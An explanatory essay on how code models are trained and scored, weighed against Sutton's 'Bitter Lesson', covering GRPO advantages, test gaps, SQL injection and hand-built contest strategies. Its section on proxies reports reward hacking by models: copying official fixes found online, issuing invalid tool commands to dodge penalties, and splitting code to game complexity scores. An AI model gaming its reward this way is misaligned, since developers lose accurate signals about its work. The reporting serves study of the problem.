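# The Bitter Lesson and Hand-Written Quality Criteria for Code

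## How code models are trained and how their code is scored

"The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, argues that general methods which use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. This argument bears on how companies build code models, which are language models trained to write or change software, either alone or as agents that also run commands. Developers use evaluation signals, meaning any scores or verdicts on programs, to train these models, choose between their outputs and rank the models. Many of these signals are hand-written criteria, such as tests, style rules and scoring checklists, whose content people fixed in advance instead of letting a model learn it from data. Such a criterion might be the sort of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against, or it might only state the goal, which every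 learning method needs from somewhere. Deciding which it is requires some knowledge of how code models are trained.

### Learning from several attempts at once

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's numerical weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of public text and source code. The resulting model can write fluent code but has no particular tendency to write programs that work.

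Reinforcement learning gives the model that tendency. The model writes several programs for a task, and each program earns a reward, the number that training tries to increase. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make programs with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. For code, the reward usually comes from tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to write a function that generates Fibonacci numbers. Code that passes the tests earns the reward, and code that fails any of them incurs a penalty.

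Commercial models follow the same outline. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, took an existing open model, pretrained it further on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated editing sessions. In a trial with a smaller model, versions that predicted code better after the further pretraining also earned more reward after the same reinforcement learning run.

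A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy task every attempt may earn it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, therefore compares each attempt with the others on the same task. An older method, PPO, trained a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

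advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every token in a program gets the same advantage, so a good line in a failed program becomes less likely along with the rest.

### Three programs and one set of tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that looks up a user by name in a database, and the model produces three candidates.

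```python
# Program A
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchone()

# Program B
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'").fetchone()

# Program C
def find_user(db: Connection, name: str) -> Row | None:
    """Return the user with the given name, or None."""
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = ?"
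    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
```

Program A passes the name to the database separately from the query, so the database treats it only as data. Program B pastes the name into the query, which leaves it open to SQL injection. It returns the same record as A for an ordinary name, but if a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row and the function returns a user whose name was never entered. Program C searches the wrong column, although it is the tidiest of the three, with type annotations and a line of documentation.

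If the tests use only ordinary names, A and B pass and C fails. The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is about 0.47.

| Program | Behaviour | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct and safe | 1 | +0.33 | +0.71 |
| B | correct, open to SQL injection | 1 | +0.33 | +0.71 |
| C | tidy, wrong result | 0 | −0.67 | −1.41 |

Training pushes the model towards A and B equally, even though one query is vulnerable and the other is safe. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, so A and B are still level. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, start from the same problem in the training of Xiaomi's large code agents. They point out that one passing program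 may fix the root cause with a focused change while another weakens validation or edits code outside the request, and a pass/fail reward gives both the same score.

A second signal would separate the two. If B lost half its reward for failing an attack test with a hostile name, the rewards would be 1, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

The model also stops learning from the tests once it is good at a task. If all three programs in a group pass, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one program is safe and two are not. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts will all pass or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, that is under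 1% when the model succeeds half the time and about 43% when it succeeds nine times in ten. Over a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. The formula also applies to code when tests return only pass or fail.

Adding a quality score makes these groups useful for training again, but dividing by the standard deviation can then exaggerate small differences. If three programs all pass and one gets a bonus of 0.01 for neat style, its advantage is +1.41 and the others get −0.71. That 0.01 then affects the model as strongly as the difference between working and broken code did before. The Cursor Research Team dropped the division for this reason. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping it gives less weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt fails, although a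 rare success on them may be worth learning from.

Programs like B are common when nobody asks for security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described only what the software should do. Some hidden tests checked whether it worked, and others replayed an attack against the running program. The agents wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Wu and colleagues chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred, and favoured difficult ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how often everyday code is unsafe. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the rate of working and secure code from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, the OpenAI model in the comparison. Wu and colleagues suggest that training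 agents to pass tests could be the cause of the insecure code. This fits the arithmetic above, but their experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot show whether they are right.

### Where the evidence for a score comes from

Tests are one of many signals. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers and sorts rewards into three kinds, based on whether they come from deterministic tools, comparison with a reference answer, or a learned evaluator. Sorting signals by the source of their evidence gives a slightly different division into four kinds.

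Some signals come from running the code, including whether it compiles, whether it passes its tests and how fast it is. Program C fails here, but B fails only if somebody thought to write a test that attacks it. Security benchmarks include such tests. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes these benchmarks as using ordinary unit tests for the task and separate tests for the matching harm, such as data lost through SQL injection.

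Other signals come from static analysers, which look for defects in a program's text without running it. Examples include linters, which enforce rules of style and good practice, and type checkers. Robeyns and Aitchison combined several such tools with some of their own to look for unused code, missing documentation and weak cryptography, among other things. An analyser with a rule against building queries out of strings will flag B. It will probably find nothing wrong with C, because the mistake is in what the code means rather than how it looks.

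A person or another model can also judge the code. The judge may give an overall opinion or use a rubric, a list of separate points to score. Developers can also collect many past judgements and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is. Dong and colleagues use a model as the grader. It reads all the attempts at a task side by side, runs its own checks where needed, and ranks the passing attempts on five points, including side effects and consistency with the surrounding code. A judge who knows about SQL injection would rank A above B and B above C.

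The last kind of evidence is what happens when people use the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor releases new versions of its model to users, turns their reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Users would complain about program C almost immediately, but they might keep program B for years, until somebody attacked it.

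These signals differ in how much of them people wrote in advance. Tests, linter rules and rubrics are hand-written criteria, even when a model applies the rubric. A reward model gets its criteria from data. Observed use is in between, since users supply the verdicts but engineers decide which reactions to count. Production systems tend to combine all of these. Composer 2's training rewarded coding style and good communication as well as correctness, and penalised habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The developers sometimes added rewards in the middle of training to correct new behaviours, such as when the model began to put long stretches of reasoning into code comments.

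### Proxies and reward hacking

Someone who asks for a lookup function wants the right record, no leaks and code that a colleague can change next year. A set of tests measures a small part of that, so it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every check anyone can build for a coding agent is a proxy. It reasons that people often cannot spell out everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

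Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the proxy stands for. A fourth program, for example, might recognise the names in the tests and return the expected records without touching the database. It would earn a reward of 1 but be useless. The Qwen Team classes reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes. For someone who wanted safe code, Program B is an ordinary false positive, because the tests merely left a gap. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits a weakness, for instance by finding the official fix online and copying it. Agents retrieved such solution material in 4.32% of the training attempts the team reviewed. Those attempts passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall, so training on the test result alone would reinforce the shortcut.

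After reinforcement learning without any check on behaviour, 28.57% of attempts across three benchmarks passed the tests while showing signs of a shortcut. With penalties for suspicious behaviour during training, that figure fell to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor imposed the penalties and produced these counts, so a passing attempt with a shortcut it missed would be counted as a legitimate pass.

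Models can also game signals that do not depend on tests. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. They also found a case in their own system, Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

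### What makes a signal good

The Qwen Team judges a signal by three properties. Scalability is whether developers can produce it cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness is whether its scores stay reliable on varied and hostile inputs, and as a model gets better at raising the score.

The team thinks most existing signals have only two of these properties. Unit tests scale and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the code is meant to do. Judgements by language models scale and are faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but far too slow. These are the team's own ratings, and "fairly robust" seems generous for unit tests, because the team also found that more than a quarter of attempts had passed the tests using a shortcut. Signals also differ in how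 well they scale. Robeyns and Aitchison's analysers score a program in under a second, while Dong and colleagues' grader needs about ten minutes for a group of attempts.

The Qwen Team's comparison does not include static analysers. By the same standards, they take very few resources to run and catch some of what the tests miss, but the small-functions trick suggests that at least some of their measures are easy to game. The team considers users the most faithful source, but users seldom give a clear verdict. In its records of professional engineers using a coding assistant, 76.6% of the replies after the opening request were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive.

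The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. If that is right, any criterion people write in advance will eventually stop working as a training signal, even if it describes good code well at first.

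## Sutton's argument and the objections to it

Like the fixed rewards that the Qwen Team warns about, the knowledge that researchers build into AI systems loses its value over time, according to Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. He rests his argument on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
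3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more and more computation for search and learning.

Search means trying many possible moves or answers, and learning means adjusting a system from data or experience. Sutton focuses on these two methods because they seem to keep improving no matter how much computation is added. He calls the lesson bitter because they outperform the methods that researchers had hoped would succeed.

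### Why built-in knowledge should lose

Sutton's main explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton assumed that available computation doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a fixed budget buys ten times as much after five years and about a hundred times as much after ten. If hand-written rules help a chess program as much as a tenfold increase in computation would, a rival without them will reach the program's present strength in about five years.

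However, the first program can use the faster computers too. If its rules still help, it will keep its lead, so cheaper computation alone cannot explain why programs with built-in knowledge should fall behind. Sutton's argument also requires that knowledge and computation conflict. He grants that they "need not run counter to each other", but thinks that in practice they usually do, because time spent on one is taken from the other and researchers become committed to their own approach. He adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system, which makes it harder to benefit from more computation. Critics who favour combining the two dispute this part of the argument.

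Sutton concludes that researchers should build into AI systems only methods that can discover things, not what people have already discovered. He thinks human ideas about space, objects or symmetry belong to an endlessly complex world, so nobody can write them all down in a simple form.

People have drawn stronger conclusions from the essay than this. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings. The soft reading is that methods using computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's restatement in the podcast fits the soft reading. He said AI does need elaborate algorithms, but they must improve with more computation and not depend on more human input.

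### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton supports the four observations with examples from four fields. In each field, people still designed part of the system after the change.

| Field | What people built in | What replaced it | What people still designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Expert understanding of positions | Massive search, and later learning through self-play | The rules, the win condition and the search method |
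| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search, guided by a learned estimate of who is winning | The rules, the win condition, the network and the search method |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning | The form of the model and the transcripts it learned from |
| Computer vision | Detectors for edges, simple shapes and distinctive points | Deep neural networks | Convolution and the labelled images |

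Chess supports the fourth observation less than Sutton suggests. He attributes the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to massive search. The science writer Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, agrees that search was essential, since the machine examined about 200 million positions per second. But it judged those positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match. Experts had devised many others by studying games that earlier versions of the machine had lost. Nielsen therefore considers Deep Blue a hybrid of knowledge and search.

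Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no hand-made features. This fits Sutton's account much better. People still supplied the rules and decided what counted as winning, but AlphaZero learned how to play well entirely from its own games.

The later history of chess programs is harder to classify. In 2019 the program Stockfish had a very efficient search but still judged positions by hand-written rules. According to Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, those rules held it back against Leela, which had learned from self-play as AlphaZero did. Stockfish's developers then trained a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest and put it inside their existing search. The combined program overtook Leela and has led computer chess since 2020. Breunig presents this as evidence against the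 lesson, because the developers won with a smaller model and a carefully engineered search. It is stronger evidence against the idea that the largest model always wins. Stockfish improved when learning replaced its hand-written judgements, as Sutton would predict, and search is one of the two methods he recommends.

In Go, AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. AlphaZero learned without any human games and became stronger. This is the clearest case for Sutton's argument, because both systems came from the same company and the later one used less human knowledge. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described AlphaGo as largely a bigger version of TD-Gammon, a much earlier program that learned backgammon, but he also credited its developers with a new way of searching. This human contribution is consistent with his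 essay, because a better search method helps a program discover good moves without telling it which moves are good.

Speech recognition changed more gradually. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unobserved states that produce the sounds. The hidden Markov models won, and statistical methods came to dominate language processing over the following decades. Rogers recalls the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek joking that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Hidden Markov models also rely on human assumptions about speech, but far less detailed ones than a theory of the vocal tract.

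### Convolution and the human work that remains

The sharpest early dispute was over computer vision. Sutton writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an ear in one corner can also detect it in another. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had designed convolution into the network because they already knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He argued that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this from data.

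Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, objected to the same passage on Twitter. He thought the word "only" was arbitrary, because deep learning would have failed without these assumptions. In his view, researchers had tried many ways of building in knowledge and kept the few that worked, so the useful question was which knowledge to include, when, and how.

Later work weakened their example. Nottingham, in *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On*, points to the Vision Transformer of 2020, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. It does without two assumptions built into convolution, that neighbouring pixels matter most and that the same features matter everywhere. Someone who read Sutton in 2019 could have predicted that convolution would eventually be replaced, as hand-made edge detectors had been. But convolution was the best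 available choice for years, and a researcher who refused to use it during that time would have had worse results.

Brooks's second argument concerns a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says people would not make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and they can recognise a colour under different lighting. Engineers could address the problem by building a stage for recognising colours into the network, or by collecting and labelling enough images for it to learn the difference. Brooks regards the second remedy as "just as much building knowledge in" as the first, and says that it only moves the human work to a different place.

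He is right that the work does not disappear, but the two remedies fix different things in advance. A built-in colour stage commits the network to one way of telling the signs apart, while labels give the right answer for each picture and let the network use colour, shape, lettering or something nobody thought of. Sutton objects mainly to building in a method, because it limits what the system can discover. Labels can also limit a system, for instance if the people who wrote them made mistakes or left out unusual cases.

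A reader's comment under Brooks's post suggests that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, though the commenter adds that it is not obvious how to do this. Some sciences come close to meeting this standard. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that certain particle physics problems are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the known symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests in reply that the bitter lesson applies more to fields where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Physicists can prove that a solution is wrong if it breaks an exact symmetry, whereas the chess experts of the 1990s had only rules of thumb.

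Choosing a narrow task also differs from building in knowledge about it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson but argue that specialised systems will continue to outperform general ones. They expect that, as computation grows, developers of protein-folding systems will need less knowledge about proteins, but the systems will still benefit from concentrating on them. This distinction weakens another of Breunig's examples, a model with only 27 million parameters that beat some much larger language models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Its developers had trained it on ARC problems alone, so its score is stronger evidence for specialisation than for building in rules for solving the puzzles.

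### How cheap computation will become

Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip's performance going from one year to twenty. At that pace, a chip would become only about 1.4 times as powerful in a decade, compared with the hundredfold increase in Sutton's example, and a hand-built advantage could last a whole career.

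Nielsen also expected a slowdown, but a milder one. He guessed that computation per unit of cost might still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, helped by specialised chips and three-dimensional circuits. He also expected many organisations to become willing to spend millions of dollars on training a network, which would give them more computation even if prices stopped falling. Sutton's argument needs computation to get cheaper, but not necessarily through faster general-purpose chips. Brooks argued that specialised chips still depend on human design, because they suit particular kinds of network and engineers have to decide in advance which kinds to support.

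Brooks's own "better lesson" is that people should count everything a solution requires, including human work, energy and money. He noted that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. He also worried that training was becoming too expensive for all but very large companies. Sutton now shares some of this concern. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to run a trillion-parameter system on 20 watts. In the podcast, Javed said this was impossible with current technology but plausible in five to ten years.

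Patel raised a different problem with the explanation, which assumes that computation grows exponentially while the supply of human researchers does not, so methods that need researchers' time fall behind. If AI systems become able to do research, more computation will provide more researchers, who could write as many specialised rules as anyone wanted. Sutton objected that AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping outside knowledge, and asked why anyone would want to bring it back from another machine. That is a fair reply for Go, where a system can generate unlimited experience of its own, but knowledge from another system could still be worth having where experience is slow or expensive to gather.

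### The long run and the choice of examples

The phrase "in the long run" makes Sutton's claim hard to test. If a system with built-in knowledge is ahead today, a defender of the lesson can always answer that general methods will overtake it later. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means five years, twenty or a hundred. Sutton is more specific at one point, saying that a great deal more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. But his own examples took much longer. By his account, Go followed the same pattern as chess 20 years later, and the change in language processing took decades.

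Sutton has since made a more modest claim. When Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once machines matched human intelligence, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it described 70 years and did not have to apply to the next 70. On that view, the lesson is a generalisation from past cases, and its reliability depends on how those cases were chosen.

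Sutton chose prominent examples and did not survey the field. He lists no projects that relied on computation and failed, and no built-in ideas that lasted. Nielsen names two areas of computing that he thinks are counterexamples to the lesson. In factorising whole numbers, he says, better algorithms, which came from human understanding, have contributed far more than faster hardware. His other example is operating systems, which programmers wrote by hand while neural networks were taking over image recognition. This example is weaker now that language models write a good deal of software, although that software still consists of explicit instructions. Someone could object that neither area is AI. Nielsen answers that this would limit "AI" to the problems on which hand-written methods do badly, which would make the lesson true by definition.

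The lesson is even less certain as advice to a team with a deadline. Sutton's second observation is that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so he gives a team that must deliver next year no reason to avoid it. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that a system like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Breunig recommends that product developers use hand-written logic where it helps and consider which parts a better model might soon replace.

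For an organisation that can wait, the lesson works more like an investment strategy. Nielsen cites the writer Gwern Branwen's account of OpenAI, which lacked DeepMind's staff and secure funding and so bet on simple methods with very large amounts of computation. If the bet failed, OpenAI would have lost little, because it could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Such a bet makes sense if the lesson is likely enough to hold in the case at hand, even if it does not always hold.

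### Are large language models an example of the lesson?

After Sutton wrote the essay, large language models became the most famous products of scaling. Karpathy (2025) reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at leading AI companies routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will improve automatically with more computation. They assume that language models qualify because the models improve predictably as developers spend more on training.

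Sutton is less sure. He told Patel that language models are a way of using massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more case of human knowledge helping at first and then holding a field back. His company is developing such systems, so he has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in this prediction. In the Sequoia podcast he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He also praised them as an amazing scientific breakthrough, but estimated that fluent use of language makes up only about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. The student newspaper The Tech (2026), reporting on a lecture he gave at MIT in May 2026, said he regards them as a "dead end" for superintelligence.

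Rogers thinks Sutton's essay has a loophole. Sutton warned researchers against using their own knowledge of a subject, but said nothing about the knowledge of the millions of people whose writing a model learns from. She argues that games were a misleading model for language because a program can generate as many games as it needs, whereas people have to write every useful text. She notes that developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and compares this to the older practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand. Both methods cover common cases well but miss an unknown number of rare ones. She concludes that a system that models human knowledge will always depend on people to supply it.

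Code falls between games and ordinary text. People wrote the programs that a code model learns from in pretraining, but a computer can run a new program and return the result without anybody writing anything more.

Developers also pay for human knowledge directly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on questions and worked answers from experts to the era of expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' reasoning as explicit rules. The experts now provide examples instead of rules. If Millidge is right, part of the recent improvement in language models comes from the kind of effort that Sutton expected to stop producing gains.

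In the podcast, Sutton called artificial training data "a big mistake", arguing that any program for generating data describes a world far simpler than the real one. Javed added that people still have to decide which generated data is good. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that some newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that their engineers have to keep fixing the simulation whenever it turns out to differ from real roads, and that he would rather have the system learn its own simulation from experience and correct it. He also named Cursor's autocomplete model and Composer as models that already continue to learn from use, but he considers their method inefficient because it pools data from many users and cannot teach one user's copy something specific.

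The main reply to Sutton is that a model can start with human text and learn from experience afterwards. Sutton accepts that this could work in principle, but told Patel that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", and speculated that this is because researchers become locked into it. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepts that current models have real gaps, such as their inability to keep learning while in use. But he sees imitation and reinforcement learning as parts of one continuum, and compares human text to fossil fuel, a necessary intermediate stage. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is harsher, and accuses Sutton of a kind of essentialism, saying he rules out abilities that language models already show because of what he thinks the models are.

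Karpathy thinks AlphaZero, one of Sutton's favourite examples, shows little about the wider world because Go is a simple, closed environment. Sutton also cites animals, which learn without a library of human text, but Karpathy answers that they do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within a few dozen minutes, which he attributes to abilities that evolution encoded in its genes. Developers cannot repeat evolution, so they use pretraining on internet documents as a crude substitute, then apply reinforcement learning. Karpathy concludes that language models follow the bitter lesson in practice, compared with most earlier approaches, but not in its pure form.

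For code, the evidence so far supports Karpathy and Patel. No system that learned to program entirely from its own experience has replaced models like Composer, which started from human code. Sutton could still be right, since he is predicting what will happen when human data runs out. But his claim that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice does not fit code models yet.

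### Who decides what counts as winning

Breunig notes that each of Sutton's four fields also had an objective that was easy to measure. A game of chess or Go has a winner, a transcript either matches the spoken words or does not, and people can usually agree on what a photograph shows. A chess program that wins in a strange way has still won, because the rules leave no room for cheating. Breunig says that most organisations find it very hard to define what they want, and that the measures they settle on are easy to game.

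In chess, computation replaced hand-written knowledge of how to play, but Deep Blue and AlphaZero both still played for checkmate, the goal people had defined. Peike Li describes a more general pattern in which human knowledge keeps "moving upstream". Learning first took over the design of features, while people continued to design architectures, objectives and evaluations. Li expects automation to reach some of these too, and thinks reinforcement learning is already automating part of the work on objectives.

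Sutton's essay is about the knowledge and methods inside a system and says very little about who should set the objective. In the interview with Patel, he treated the reward as arbitrary and winning as the obvious choice for chess. Software has no equivalent of checkmate, so somebody has to decide what a good program is before a model can learn to write one. The essay does not settle whether a hand-written test or style rule counts as built-in knowledge, like Deep Blue's rule about rooks, or as part of the objective, like the definition of checkmate.

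## Hand-engineered software techniques against newer general models

People have worked not only on defining what a good program is but also on getting models to write one. They divide a task among several agents, tell the model to plan before it writes, or generate thousands of programs and filter them with rules. These methods resemble Deep Blue's chess knowledge more closely than a test does, because they concern how to reach a goal rather than what the goal is. They are therefore a good way to check whether Sutton's lesson has held for software.

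### Contest strategies that a later model did not need

Programming contests are about as close as software gets to chess, since hidden tests decide the score. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report by OpenAI, compares two OpenAI systems on these contests. OpenAI built the first, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for school students, by training the reasoning model o1 further on programming problems and adding a hand-designed strategy for choosing which programs to submit. The second, the later model o3, had more reinforcement learning and no such strategy.

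o1-ioi needed the strategy because it could write far more programs than the 50 per problem that the rules let it submit. The engineers split each problem into its separately scored parts and sampled 10,000 programs for each part. The model also wrote 256 test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failing the public examples or the model's own tests. The engineers had tuned these penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The system then submitted programs for each part in turn, starting with the hardest.

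In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. Choosing its 50 submissions per problem at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection strategy added nearly 60. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same submission limit, and it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI sampled only about 1,000 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

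The results on Codeforces, a contest site that rates its users, were similar. The full strategy raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214, while o3 reached 2724 without it. The strategy's simplest rule, discarding programs that failed the public examples, accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained, and the rest of the strategy added 122.

During its own reasoning, o3 did some of what engineers had programmed into o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI says this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning. If so, o3 is a good example of what Sutton recommends, a system that discovers methods for itself.

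OpenAI never combined the hand-built strategy with o3, so the comparison doesn't show whether the strategy would have helped it. The version of o3 that took the olympiad test also had newer training data. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the strategy, o1-ioi scored 362.14, enough for a gold medal. This suggests that choosing which programs to submit was still a serious bottleneck for the older system, since it had already written good enough programs but the hand-built rules had not selected them.

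Similar strategies remain in use with other models. Even when the strongest model no longer needs them, they can still help teams working with weaker or cheaper ones. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold medal score at IOI 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The system also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits them in rotation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines rewards from running code with repeated refinement of each answer during the contest.

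### Thirty-five techniques against one prompt

Software engineering researchers have published many methods of this kind. At the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's flagship conference, the share of research papers that mention large language models in their abstracts rose from 2% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the techniques from ICSE 2026 a newer model could already replace.

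The University of Virginia researchers started with all 321 papers. They removed those that proposed no technique, used no language model or lacked suitable data, along with 19 whose inputs were too large for their budget. They then drew 35 of the remaining 47 at random. For each one, a language model read the paper and a few sample inputs and outputs, then wrote a prompt for the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, answered each test item in a single call. It could not run code, use tools or revise its answer. The researchers scored the answers with each paper's own measures and compared them with the published results, most of which came from older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

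The prompt did better than the original technique for 13 papers, did worse for 13 and gave mixed results for nine. The study's headline range runs from 37%, which counts only the papers where the prompt did better, to 63%, which also counts the mixed results.

Counting a mixed result as a replacement is generous. One of the nine techniques, EchoFuzz, looks for vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). It found 103 of 111 vulnerabilities with no false alarms. The prompt found all 111 but raised 176 false alarms, and few security teams would accept that many to find eight more vulnerabilities.

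Some of the clear wins are also doubtful. The researchers tried two versions of each prompt, one describing only the task and one adding the paper's method as a list of steps, and counted the better result. Two of the 13 wins depended on the version that included the method. Another win was over a technique for repairing programs in 11 languages, but the prompt's success rate in Java was at best 66%, compared with 86% for the original. But the researchers made the replacement as simple as possible, and Anthropic had released stronger models before they finished. A serious attempt to replace these techniques would probably have succeeded more often.

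The prompt did best at writing code, where it beat six of nine techniques, and at repairing it, where it beat three of six. It was much worse at finding bugs, with one win and seven losses in 11 papers. Results also varied with the approach behind each technique. Papers that used more than one approach appear in several rows of the table.

| What the technique relied on | Prompt better | Mixed | Prompt worse |
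|---|---|---|---|
| Generating several candidates and choosing one | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividing the work into reasoning steps or agents | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Feedback from tests, compilers or other checks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restricting the model's input or output | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Further training of the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supplying facts about the project | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rules or parsers for a specialised field | 1 | 0 | 4 |

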